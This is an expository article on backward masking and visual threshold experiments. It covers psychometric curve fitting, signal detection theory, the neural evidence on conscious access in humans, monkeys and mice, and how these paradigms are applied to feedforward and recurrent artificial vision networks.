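# Backward masking and visual threshold experiments on artificial vision networks

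## What masking and threshold experiments measure

In backward masking, a later image impairs the perception of an earlier one. A target appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and a second image, the mask, follows at or near the same place. If the mask comes soon enough, the observer recognises the target less well or reports not seeing it at all. Psychologists have studied masking for some 140 years (Breitmeyer, 2008, *Visual masking*), partly for its own sake and partly to time the stages of vision.

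Masking is one of several threshold experiments, which make an image harder and harder to see until performance fails. Others hide more and more of an object or lower the contrast of a pattern. Since the 2010s researchers have given these tests to artificial neural networks that recognise images. Some of these networks pass signals straight from input to output, while others contain loops, as the visual cortex does. The results show whether networks fail at the same point as people, and as abruptly. It is harder to tell whether they fail for the same reason, since one prominent theory links the human masking threshold to a sudden change in brain activity that makes an image available to consciousness.

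### A masking trial

Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, tested twelve people with a procedure that contains all the usual parts. Each trial began with four moving dots that converged on a central cross, where the participant had to keep looking. A digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) then appeared for 16 ms at one of four positions around the cross. After a variable delay, a mask of two Ms and two Es appeared for 250 ms, surrounding the digit's position without touching it. Nothing further happened for 800 ms, so that scalp electrodes could record brain activity undisturbed. The participant then had to say whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, guessing if necessary. Finally, the participant rated how visible the digit had been by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility".

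The experimenters varied the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the time from the onset of the target to the onset of the mask. They used six SOAs between 16 and 100 ms, one screen refresh apart, in random order. On 80 of the 592 trials, they showed a mask but no digit, to measure how often people reported seeing a digit anyway.

Other laboratories use different procedures, and some of the differences matter. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) had participants fixate for 500 ms and then showed them a picture of an animal, a chair, a face, a fruit or a vehicle. After 25 to 150 ms, a noise pattern replaced the picture for 500 ms, and participants chose among the five categories. The picture stayed on until the mask appeared, so a shorter SOA also meant a shorter exposure. The experiment therefore included a comparison condition in which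 a plain gray screen replaced the noise. Exposure was the same in both conditions, so the difference in results measures the mask's effect.

Masks also differ in where they act. Breitmeyer places the effect of a plain flash of light largely in the retina, while pattern masking and metacontrast, in which the mask borders the target without covering it, depend on the cortex. Performance does not always rise steadily with SOA. Dehaene (2009), in *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes*, describes masking conditions that produce a U-shaped curve, in which visibility first falls and then recovers as the SOA grows. Most of the comparisons with networks concern the simpler case, in which a longer SOA improves performance.

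An occlusion experiment varies how much of an object is visible, rather than the SOA. Tang and colleagues made 40 partial versions of each of 325 objects by revealing randomly chosen parts, for a total of 13,000 images. They also varied the SOA, so they could plot accuracy against either quantity. A contrast experiment varies how strongly a pattern's light and dark areas differ. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) gave patches of filtered noise at 160 contrast levels to models that accept images and answer in words, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. Contrast masking is a different procedure, in which a second pattern hides a faint one while both are on the screen, so there is no delay and no SOA.

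### The psychometric function

Plot accuracy against SOA, visible area or contrast, and the points often trace an S. The psychometric function is the smooth curve that researchers fit through them. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give a general form with four parameters. With the Weibull function at its core, a common choice, it reads:

P(x) = g + (1 − g − l)(1 − exp(−(x/a)^b))

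Here x is the SOA or another variable the experimenter changes, and P(x) is the proportion of correct answers. The chance level g is the accuracy of pure guessing, which is one divided by the number of possible answers. The lapse rate l is the rate of errors unrelated to the stimulus, such as when an observer blinks. g sets the floor of the curve and l sets its ceiling. In a yes/no task, g is instead the rate of answering "yes" when there is no stimulus, and l is the rate of missing even a strong stimulus.

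The threshold parameter a sets where the curve rises. When x equals a, the exponential term is 1/e, so the curve is 63% of the way from floor to ceiling for any value of b. The shape parameter b sets how steeply the curve rises.

Take an invented experiment with five possible answers, so that g = 0.2, a lapse rate of 0.02 and a threshold parameter of 50 ms. Two observers differ only in b:

| SOA | Accuracy with b = 3 | Accuracy with b = 1 |
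|---|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 50 ms | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 ms | 0.98 | 0.87 |

At 50 ms the two observers are equally accurate. At 25 ms the observer with b = 3 is close to guessing, while the observer with b = 1 still gets half the answers right. The slope at x = a is (1 − g − l)b/(ae), where e is about 2.718, which gives 1.7 percentage points per millisecond for b = 3 and 0.6 for b = 1. The steep curve covers the middle 80% of its climb between about 24 and 66 ms, and the gradual one between about 5 and 115 ms. A claim that a network "fails at the same point" as people is therefore a claim about a, and the network's accuracy could still fall more or less sharply than theirs.

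The threshold itself depends on a convention. Wichmann and Hill usually take it halfway up the curve, at 50% rather than 63%. The two observers' thresholds, which match at 63%, are then about 44 and 35 ms. Del Cul and colleagues used the curve's inflection point, where it is steepest, but the curve with b = 1 has none. A fair comparison needs one rule for both sides. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) compares people with an image-based model at judging correlations in charts. Its human data came from an earlier experiment with a different criterion, so the researchers refitted the human answers with the same Weibull function as the model's and took the 75%-correct point for both.

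Units cause a further difficulty. Accuracy per millisecond and accuracy per network step are not comparable quantities, but b has no unit. Stretching the time axis by a constant factor changes a and leaves b alone. Palamedes Toolbox's *The Weibull Family of Psychometric Functions* illustrates the consequence for plots: curves that differ only in threshold are shifted copies of each other on a logarithmic axis, yet have different shapes on a linear one. An observer with a high threshold can thus look more gradual than another with the same b. (The trick works only if network steps are proportional to milliseconds. A fixed delay before the first step would spoil it.)

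Slope estimates are also sensitive to occasional lapses. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer with a perfect score at the strongest stimulus blinks on the last of 50 trials and guesses wrong. This one error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if the fit assumes that lapses never happen, but barely changes it if the fit allows a small lapse rate. Networks also misclassify some perfectly clear images, so a fit that forces their ceiling to 100% has the same problem.

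### Correct answers, visibility and sensitivity

People can perform better than chance on a forced-choice task even when they report not seeing the stimulus. Del Cul and colleagues counted a digit as "seen" when a participant's visibility rating exceeded a quarter of the scale. Participants gave ratings above this cut-off on only 0.3% of trials without a digit and on 97.4% of trials with the longest SOA. On trials below the cut-off, they were still better than chance at comparing the digit with five when the SOA was 50 or 66 ms.

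Either measure could define the limit of conscious vision, and Dehaene argues for using people's reports. An objective rule counts a stimulus as unconscious only if people perform at chance, so it classes as conscious many stimuli that people deny seeing. It also depends on the task, since people can perform at chance in one test and above chance in another with the same stimulus. A long-standing objection to reports is that two people with identical vision may differ in how sure they want to be before they say "seen".

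Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies at random and tends to be larger when a target is present. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a response criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a target, in units of its random spread. To compute it, convert the hit rate ("yes" with a target) and the false-alarm rate ("yes" without one) to positions z on the normal curve and subtract:

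d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose one observer says "yes" on 69% of trials with a target and 31% of trials without one, which gives a d′ of about 1. A more cautious observer who says "yes" on 31% of target trials and 7% of empty ones also has a d′ of about 1. The cautious observer reports the target less than half as often but sees it about equally well, because the two observers differ only in their criterion.

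A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell target from no target, or one answer from another, and experimenters often use it as the criterion for an invisible stimulus. In *Subliminal enhancement of predictive effects during syntactic processing*, a brain-recording study of grammar, the average d′ for masked verbs was 0.78 when the verb lasted 50 ms, 0.40 at 40 ms and 0.02 at 34 ms. The researchers therefore used 34 ms when they wanted people to be unaware of the verbs. But at 17 ms d′ was 0.16, which was statistically significant until they corrected for the number of durations tested. Dehaene raises this kind of problem when he objects that d′ hardly ever reaches zero, so whether a stimulus counts as invisible depends on the number of trials.

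The same distinction between sensitivity and bias applies to machines. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) reports curves for people and vision models that judged images on a continuum from duck to rabbit. It measures bias as the distance between the middle of the continuum and the point where both answers are equally likely, and sensitivity as the slope at that point. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues define contrast sensitivity as one divided by the contrast at which a model answers "yes" half the time. That number depends on both d′ and the criterion, and the models' answers did shift with the wording of the question. Their curve also sets g and l to zero, so it cannot account for a model that reports patterns in blank images.

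Most image classifiers produce only the forced choice, with no separate report of whether the target was seen. A researcher can treat the probability that a network assigns to its answer as a kind of rating, but that probability is computed from the same output scores as the answer.

### Feedforward and recurrent networks

An artificial vision network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In a feedforward network, the image enters the first layer, each layer sends its output to a later one, and the last layer produces a score for each category. AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, recurs in this literature. To test such a network on new material, researchers often attach a readout, a simple classifier that they train on the activity of one layer. Tang and colleagues trained theirs only on whole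 objects and then tested it on partial ones, so that the model had no specific training on their partial images.

A recurrent network has loops as well. In the terms of van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, lateral connections return an area's output to the same area for the next round of processing, and feedback connections carry it to an earlier area. The network's state now depends on its own past. Tang and colleagues added lateral connections to a late layer of AlexNet, whose activity h then followed the rule

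h_t = f(W h_{t−1}, x)

where x is the input from the layer below, W holds the weights of the loop and f is a nonlinear function. One application of the rule is one time step. The SOA of such a network is the number of time steps between target and mask, and Tang and colleagues warn that it does not translate directly into milliseconds. An ordinary feedforward classifier has no SOA at all. Its units turn input into output at once, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out, whereas biological neurons take time to respond even in a circuit without loops.

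The distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks is less sharp than it seems, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of time steps can be unrolled into a feedforward network that gives exactly the same output. The unrolled network contains one copy of the original for each step, and each loop becomes a connection to the next copy. A network of three areas that runs for three steps becomes a chain of nine areas, with all connections pointing towards the output. A masking trial can still be run on the unrolled network, with the early copies receiving the target and the later copies receiving the mask.

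Repetition distinguishes an unrolled recurrent network from an ordinary feedforward one. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) compares four steps of recursion, which apply one learned function four times, f(f(f(f(h)))), with a four-layer feedforward network, which applies four different functions, f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(h)))). Both have the same computational depth, the largest number of successive transformations between input and output. A recurrent network gains depth by running longer, so when it recognises masked or hidden objects better than a feedforward network, the cause may be the recurrence or the extra depth.

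Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte reject the conclusion that recurrence is therefore dispensable. They argue that a feedforward network is a special case of a recurrent one, with the loops missing, and that many recurrent networks become impossibly large when unrolled. The layer that Tang and colleagues modified has 4,096 units, all connected to one another, which makes about 17 million weights. They ran it for up to 256 steps, so an unrolled version that stored the weights separately for each step would need over four billion. Unrolling also requires fixing the number of steps in advance, while a recurrent network can stop early on an easy image and continue on a hard one. Whether the equivalence matters for consciousness is a separate dispute.

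### Conscious access and the two readings of a curve

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a mongrel concept and distinguishes two kinds. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Access consciousness is the availability of a content for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes the word "poised" in Block's definition to mean a kind of disposition. On this reading, a person can have access to a digit without ever naming it, as long as the digit is ready for use in reasoning, speech and action.

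Most masking research uses the term "conscious access" for the state in which a content is available for uses such as reporting. A visibility rating is a report, so it is fairly direct evidence about access. It is evidence about experience only if experience and access occur together. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block (2008) asks how anyone could separate the neural basis of experience from the mechanisms that produce reports.

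Global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene and his colleagues defend, is a theory of access. It holds that activity from a stimulus either fades or crosses a threshold and sets off ignition, in which loops between distant brain areas amplify the activity, and it suddenly spreads, sustains itself and reaches the systems for speech, memory and action. In people, this transition occurs at an SOA of roughly 50 ms under masking.

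If a network's curve matches the human one in both threshold and slope, the network may have access-like dynamics, in which case it jumps between two states, stays in the higher one after the input ends, and makes the content available to several readouts. Or it may share only a perceptual limit with people, because the mask destroys information at a similar rate in both. Ignition isn't needed to explain this second kind of match. In *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, the model's thresholds for telling two correlations apart agreed closely with the human average, and the natural explanation is that charts give the model and people about the same evidence.

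The formula for the curve fits either reading. At 50 ms, the steep observer in the invented example was right 69% of the time. The target may have got through completely on 63% of trials, with 98% correct answers, and not at all on the other 37%, when the observer guessed and was right one time in five, which averages to 69%. Or every trial could have delivered the same blurred evidence, good enough for 69% accuracy. The two accounts can agree in this way at every SOA, so distinguishing them requires evidence from single trials or from inside the system.

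## What a mask disrupts in human and animal brains

Much of the human pattern that researchers try to reproduce in networks comes from the digit experiment of Del Cul and colleagues. Twelve participants judged masked digits while 128 scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. The researchers could then compare two curves, one showing how often people reported seeing the digit at each SOA and the other showing how strongly the brain responded to it at each stage of processing.

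### The threshold near 50 ms

Participants' reports changed from mostly "not seen" to mostly "seen" as the SOA increased from 33 to 66 ms, but changed much less between 16 and 33 ms or between 66 and 83 ms. The average threshold estimated from the fitted curves was 43.9 ms for reports and 40.8 ms for comparing the digit with five. The usual figure of 50 ms is a round number, and individual thresholds had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 ms.

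People with a high threshold on one measure tended to have a high threshold on the other (r² = 0.747). Del Cul and colleagues concluded that a single transition governs both reports and simple decisions about the digit. However, the correlation is based on ten people. It leaves out one participant whose reports had an ordinary threshold of 52 ms but who compared 82.8% of digits correctly at an SOA of 33 ms, and another whose accuracy data were lost to a hardware fault.

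Scalp electrodes pick up a series of voltage peaks after a stimulus. Researchers label the positive ones P and the negative ones N, and number them roughly by order. A masked digit produces two overlapping series, one from the digit and one from the mask. To separate them, Del Cul and colleagues aligned the recordings on the mask, subtracted the response to a mask without a digit, and realigned the remainder on the digit. This left five peaks that the digit had evoked:

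| Peak | Approximate start of the activity | Size as the SOA grows | Seen and unseen digits at 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1a | 85 ms | No significant change | No difference |
| P1b | 115 ms | Rises quickly, then levels off | No difference |
| N1 | 150 ms | No significant change | No difference |
| N2 | 180 ms | Rises quickly, then levels off | No difference |
| P3 | 270–300 ms | S-shaped rise | Larger for seen digits |

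Only the P3 followed the curve of people's reports. The test was whether a peak grew more between SOAs of 33 and 66 ms than in the intervals on either side combined, and the other four peaks failed it. The P3's curve was also significantly more S-shaped than that of the N2 before it. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers kept the SOA at 50 ms and sorted trials by what nine of the participants reported. Activity on seen and unseen trials was the same at first and diverged at about 270 ms.

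The early and late activity also differed in location. Before about 300 ms, activity spread forward from the back of the brain through the visual areas. After that, it appeared almost simultaneously across frontal, parietal and temporal regions in both hemispheres, and the visual areas became active a second time. These locations are estimates, because many patterns of cortical activity could produce the same scalp voltages.

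The N2 began at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a roughly fixed time after the mask, which suggests that the mask works by ending activity that the digit started in the visual system. This activity lasted much longer than the 16 ms the digit was on the screen, and a longer SOA gave it more time.

At an SOA of 50 ms, digits that people reported not seeing still produced more activity than a mask alone, including a small P3. The P3 is therefore not a simple on-off marker of whether a digit reached the later stages. Del Cul and colleagues suggest that the digit and mask compete in the visual areas between about 140 and 270 ms, and that the full P3 reflects the outcome of this competition.

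They acknowledge that the statistical tests were only weakly significant, that a more sensitive method might find a difference before 270 ms, and that the late activity might belong to the task of reporting. They also acknowledge that a correlation does not show that this activity causes anything. The P3 curve is an average over many trials, so its S shape, like that of an accuracy curve, is consistent with either an all-or-none P3 or one that grows gradually. Sorting the trials by report does not settle this, because any graded signal that influences the report will be larger, on average, when people say "seen".

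### Feedback as the target of the mask

One explanation for how a mask can affect an image shown before it is that the mask interferes with feedback in the visual system. Signals from the target first pass up through the visual areas in a feedforward sweep. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, which neuroscientists call feedback or re-entrant processing. The mask's signals follow the same route a few tens of milliseconds later, too late to disrupt the target's feedforward sweep. But when feedback about the target reaches the lower areas, those areas are already responding to the mask.

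Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse tested this idea in monkeys in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002). V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons responds to a small patch of the image, and many prefer edges or lines of one orientation. Somewhat later, the response also depends on whether the patch belongs to a figure or to the background. The patch can be identical in both cases, so the neuron needs information from elsewhere in the image. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* reports that a mask at intermediate SOAs weakened this figure-ground signal but left the orientation preference intact. The monkeys' success at moving their eyes to the figure was more closely related to the figure-ground signal than to the orientation preference.

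The human counterpart is *Masking disrupts reentrant processing in human visual cortex* (Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme, 2007). According to a summary in *Object Substitution Masking in Schizophrenia*, masked and unmasked targets both produced strong activity towards the front of the visual areas before 110 ms, but only unmasked targets produced activity at the back of the head between 110 and 140 ms. Feedback would produce this order, with higher areas active before renewed activity in lower ones. The participants performed at chance on the masked targets, so an intact first sweep was not enough for a correct answer.

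More recent studies support the same conclusion. Dennis, Edelman-Klapper and colleagues (2025), in *Population responses in V1 encodes stimulus visibility in backward masking*, used a voltage-sensitive dye to image V1 in monkeys that were judging the orientation of masked targets. At short SOAs the monkeys answered more slowly and less accurately, and the figure-ground signal was weaker. Crouzet, Overgaard and Busch (2014), in *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*, studied only behaviour. If masks spare the first sweep, they should not affect responses that start before any feedback arrives. The study measured saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes towards a target. Masking did not impair the fastest saccades, but low contrast did, as one would expect if the signal is weak from the start.

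Lamme's group and Dehaene's group agree that a mask leaves much of the early response intact, but they disagree about how much further activity conscious vision needs. Lamme holds that feedback within the visual areas is enough. In *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing leading up to visual perception*, Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2008) conclude that perception emerges just after the first sweep of activity, and that repeated loops then carry the signal to frontal and parietal areas. Del Cul and colleagues, from Dehaene's group, reply that the P1b and N2 responses they measured, which may reflect this local feedback, were the same for seen and unseen digits.

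### Rival accounts of masking

A simpler explanation is that target and mask merge. If the visual system pools light over some tens of milliseconds, two images in quick succession blend, and the target is hard to make out. This may happen at the shortest delays. At an SOA of 16 ms, Del Cul and colleagues found that nearly all the peaks shrank, and they suggest that some masking had already taken place before the cortex. But at 33 ms the N1 was close to full strength although people still missed most digits, so an early blend cannot explain the threshold. Merging also fails to explain metacontrast, in which the mask borders the target. Blending should be strongest when target and mask appear together, but *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* reports that in daylight viewing there is no masking then, and that metacontrast is strongest at an SOA of about 100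 ms.

On an interruption account, the brain represents the target well, but the mask cuts that representation short. Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995), in *Cortical correlate of pattern backward masking*, recorded from single neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area that responds to shapes. The neurons began to signal the shape as usual, and the mask ended that signal early. The N2 in the digit experiment behaved the same way. Interruption does not require feedback, because a neuron that fires selectively for 40 ms provides less evidence than one that fires for 200 ms. It is still compatible with feedback, since feedback loops may keep the neurons firing after the picture has gone.

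Macknik and Martinez-Conde (2008), in *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing*, reject the feedback account outright and attribute masking to lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Many neurons in V1 fire a burst when a stimulus appears and another, the after-discharge, when it ends. In Macknik and Livingstone's 1998 recordings, a mask shown after the target suppressed the after-discharge, whereas a mask shown before it suppressed the first burst. Macknik and Martinez-Conde also varied the durations of target and mask in an experiment with 25 people. The SOA at which masking peaked shifted with these durations, but the interval at peak masking from the end of the target to the end of the mask was more stable, at about 100 ms.

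Macknik and Martinez-Conde argue that the timing of late activity in V1 is evidence against Lamme's view that it is feedback from higher areas. Feedback triggered by the target's appearance should arrive at a fixed delay, but the after-discharge comes later when the target lasts longer, so a higher area would have to predict when the target will end to cause it. They also point to evidence that small eye movements could have produced the figure-ground signals in Lamme's recordings. An earlier experiment by Lamme's group supports the feedback account, because late V1 responses fell after surgeons removed a monkey's higher visual areas. Macknik and Martinez-Conde object that such surgery damages the brain too much to show which process it disturbed.

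Their timing argument is good evidence that some late activity in V1 comes from the end of the stimulus. It is weaker evidence about the figure-ground signal, since an after-discharge alone does not explain why a neuron should respond more to a figure than to the same texture in the background. *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition* (Supèr and Romeo, 2012) partly fills this gap with a computer model of spiking neurons. In the model, inhibition triggered by the mask's onset and end was enough to suppress the response to a brief target, and the results resembled several findings from people and animals. The model shows that inhibition could produce masking, but not whether it does so in the brain.

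Del Cul and colleagues always showed the digit for 16 ms and the mask for 250 ms, so the interval between the end of the digit and the end of the mask was always the SOA plus 234 ms. Their threshold could therefore be a threshold in either the SOA or that interval, which matters when comparing results across laboratories.

The strongest case for feedback comes from object-substitution masking, which seems hard to explain by inhibition. A target and a few surrounding dots appear together. People identify the target well if the dots disappear with it, but they do worse the longer the dots stay on alone. In the main theory of this effect, Di Lollo, Enns and Rensink (2000) proposed that the first sweep of activity gives higher areas only a tentative interpretation of what is present. The higher areas send that interpretation back to be compared with activity in the lower areas, and the cycle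 repeats until the two match. If only the dots remain on the screen, the lower areas represent only dots, so the system settles on the dots and the person doesn't perceive the target.

Macknik and Martinez-Conde answer that lateral inhibition also exists in the areas that process whole objects, so one object could suppress another there even if the two don't touch on the screen. In *Reentrant processing mediates object substitution masking*, Di Lollo (2014) argues against a different feedforward account, in which masking occurs because attention reaches the target after its trace has faded. He argues that this account conflicts with behavioural and brain-recording evidence and that its central assumption is ad hoc.

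Different accounts may be right for different masks and timings. A digit surrounded by letters, a noise pattern and four lingering dots may affect the brain differently, and the same mask may have different effects at 16 and at 50 ms. The evidence that masks often leave the first sweep of activity intact is fairly strong, because it comes from monkeys, scalp recordings and eye movements. The evidence that masks work by disrupting feedback is weaker. It relies on activity being late, which can be due to feedback but can also happen because the activity outlasted the stimulus or was triggered by the stimulus ending.

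### Switching off the cortex in mice

Recordings show what happens alongside masking, but finding its cause requires intervening, as a team at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, did in *Backward masking in mice requires visual cortex* (2023). According to the Allen Institute's *Delving into the science of a mystifying optical illusion*, the team trained 16 mice to turn a small wheel towards the side of the screen on which an image flashed. A mask on both sides, directly after the image, made them choose the wrong side much more often. Sixteen people did the same task by pressing a key, with very similar results. Tiny Blue Dot's *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice* gives an SOA of 17 ms as an example of strong masking, and reports that the mice could detect the target once the SOA exceeded 50 ms.

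The mice often got the masked target's side wrong, but the researchers could tell from the activity of neurons in V1 which side it had been on, with nearly perfect accuracy. They then used optogenetics, which can suppress chosen neurons with a flash of light, to shut down V1 just as its response to the mask would have begun, and the mice went back to choosing correctly.

The team explains this with a model that keeps two running totals of evidence, one for left and one for right. The first spikes from V1 favour the correct side and can trigger a correct response on their own. If the response has not yet started, activity from the mask adds to both totals and obscures the difference between them. In the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Visual Perception*, the team concludes that target and mask first become confused downstream of V1. This is evidence against the two blending in the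 eye or in V1, at least for this task.

The result also challenges a simple feedback account. Shutting down V1 removes its response to the mask, but also any later response to the target, including whatever feedback would have added. The mice were still accurate. The first spikes were therefore enough to tell left from right, and the mask impaired performance by adding misleading evidence. Separating a figure from its background may well require more, but the experiment did not test that.

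It is unclear how far these findings extend to awareness. The Allen Institute infers from the errors that masked mice no longer perceived the target, but the mice could not report what they saw, and an animal can make errors about something it saw or act correctly on something it did not. The human results support the inference a little, because volunteers' visibility ratings fell along with their accuracy. The comparison between rodents and humans looks less secure in light of two rat studies, titled *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* and *Differences in perceptual masking between humans and rats*.

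### Equal performance with different causes

People also miss things because their attention is elsewhere. In the attentional blink, an observer looks for two targets in a rapid stream of images and often misses the second if it comes 200 to 300 ms after the first. Earlier studies found that masking disturbs visual processing more than the attentional blink does. But masking also made people perform much worse than the blink did, so the difference in processing might have reflected difficulty alone.

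Noorman and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, removed that problem by adjusting the contrast of the mask until masking and the attentional blink made the task equally hard. Their 30 participants looked for a Kanizsa triangle, an illusory shape that people see between three black discs with wedges cut out of them. In some images, the discs were turned so that no triangle appeared. Neither accuracy nor metacognition (how well people's confidence tracked whether they were right) differed significantly between the two conditions.

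The researchers then trained a classifier to detect features of the image from the scalp recordings. It could detect a simple difference in contrast at about 75 to 95 ms, and neither masking nor the blink affected this much. Between 200 and 250 ms, it could detect whether the illusion was present from electrodes over the visual areas, and masking impaired this signal considerably more than the blink did. When a further analysis separated the illusion from the mere alignment of edges, the signal specific to the illusion survived the blink intact but was abolished by masking. From 375 to 475 ms, masking and the blink reduced the signal equally, and only this late signal tracked the participants' performance.

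Noorman and colleagues interpret the three windows as the feedforward sweep, local feedback within the visual areas, and exchange between distant parts of the brain. They acknowledge that they inferred these labels from timing and location. Even if the labels are wrong, masking and inattention disturbed the brain at different stages while producing the same accuracy and the same quality of confidence. If two conditions in humans can match in behaviour but differ in the brain, a behavioural match between a person and a network gives even less reason to assume that they fail in the same way.

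### Whether awareness switches on or fades in

At intermediate SOAs, participants in the digit experiment mostly gave ratings near either end of the scale. Few ratings fell around a quarter of the way along, where Del Cul and colleagues drew the line between unseen and seen. This looks like all-or-none perception, which workspace theory predicts.

It could also reflect how people use scales. Only the two ends had labels, so a participant who was fairly sure of having seen something might have moved the cursor to the far end. As precautions, Del Cul and colleagues told participants to rate as finely as possible and without hurry, and they started the cursor at a random position. Earlier work had also shown that the method could detect small changes in perception.

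Other scales have given different results. Ramsøy and Overgaard (2004), in *Introspection and subliminal perception*, had participants develop their own categories for how clearly they saw briefly flashed shapes. They settled on four, including "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" image between the extremes. Windey, Gevers and Cleeremans (2013), in *Subjective visibility depends on level of processing*, showed people coloured digits and asked about either the colour or the number. Visibility rose more gradually in the colour task than in the number task, which may reconcile the results. Del Cul and colleagues used a number task, so their sharp threshold may apply more to recognising what a symbol means than to seeing a patch of colour.

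### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

Reports and accuracy agreed closely in the digit experiment, but they don't always match. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) used metacontrast with a U-shaped curve to find two SOAs, one on each side of the dip, at which people were equally good at telling a square from a diamond. At the longer SOA, people said more often that they had seen the target and less often that they had guessed. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex at the longer SOA, but no such difference in the visual areas.

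Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, object that the displays at the two SOAs look different. People may attend to different cues in each and shift their criterion for saying "seen", so their reports could differ even if their experience does not. Lau could reply using the higher-order theory of consciousness he defends. On that theory, being aware of a stimulus depends partly on the brain judging its own visual signal to be reliable, so a change in that judgement would be a change in awareness. Anyone who rejects the theory has little reason to accept this reply. Either way, accuracy alone does not determine what people report.

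### Removing the report

Anyone who rates a digit as visible also has to decide on an answer, remember it and prepare to give it. The P3 may partly reflect these steps, and Noorman and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own late signal. Sergent and colleagues (2021) addressed this doubt in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*. They played speech sounds in noise, close to the limit of hearing, to people who either reported what they heard or listened without a task. They also examined the variation between single trials, which averaging hides.

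From about 250 to 300 ms after a sound near the threshold, trials fell into two groups, with strong late activity in one and almost none in the other. If activity grew by degrees, responses would have clustered around a middle value. The two groups appeared whether or not listeners had a task. In the version without a task, the researchers occasionally interrupted to ask what was on the listener's mind, and the late activity predicted the answers. Some frontal activity was present only when people had to report.

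This is better evidence for a sudden transition than the averaged P3, though it concerns hearing and involves no mask. It also weakens the theory somewhat, because part of the frontal activity seems to be related to the task. Block (2019), in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, objects more generally that a person who does not have to report a stimulus may still notice it and think about it, so late activity could reflect the thought that follows an experience. Sergent and colleagues' occasional questions show that the activity correlates with what people had in mind, which is close to the definition of access, but they cannot show that there was no experience on the other trials.

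For the largest test so far, reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of both theories, who committed to predictions before the data came in. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure and locates it mainly at the back of the cortex. The team showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

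The results contradicted predictions of both theories. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition when an image disappeared, since the content of consciousness changes at that moment, but the team largely failed to find it. Frontal areas carried information about an image's category but much less about some other details that people could see, such as which way a face was turned. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, and the team did not find that either. Supporters of workspace theory can argue that participants had no reason to attend to an image's disappearance and may never have accessed it. That is possible, but the theory's supporters had agreed to the prediction in advance. None of the images was masked or near the visual threshold, so the project did not test whether a flashed digit becomes visible all at once.

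## Comparing masked people with networks that see no mask

Most studies that compare masked vision with artificial networks never show the network a mask. People see each picture once with a mask after it and once without, while the networks receive only the still picture. The researchers use a shallow or feedforward network as a model of masked vision and a deep or recurrent network as a model of unmasked vision. If masked people do poorly on the same kinds of picture as the shallow network, and unmasked people do as well as the deep one, the researchers conclude that the mask removes whatever processing the shallow network lacks.

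This conclusion assumes that a mask removes recurrent processing from the brain and changes little else. Recordings from people and monkeys support part of this assumption, since masks often spare the first sweep of neural activity. But a mask may also blend with the target, inhibit the response to it or add misleading evidence. Comparing masked people with unmasked networks is popular partly because an ordinary feedforward classifier has no stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA), the delay between the onset of the target and the onset of the mask.

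### Feedforward models of rapid vision

The design grew out of research on how fast people recognise things. People can report an animal in a natural scene as soon as 250 ms after it appears, and can start moving their eyes towards one after 100 to 120 ms, according to *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* (2013). Signals have to pass through several visual areas in that time. *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models* (2023) argues that most of the information must travel forwards before any loop can refine it, because nerve fibres conduct signals slowly.

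Masking experiments fitted this view. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2008) reports that at an SOA of about 30 ms, a mask had almost no effect on the first 30 ms of the responses that distinguished one kind of scene from another. VanRullen concludes that one forward pass may be enough for crude categorisation, but that awareness of the scene takes longer and probably needs feedback.

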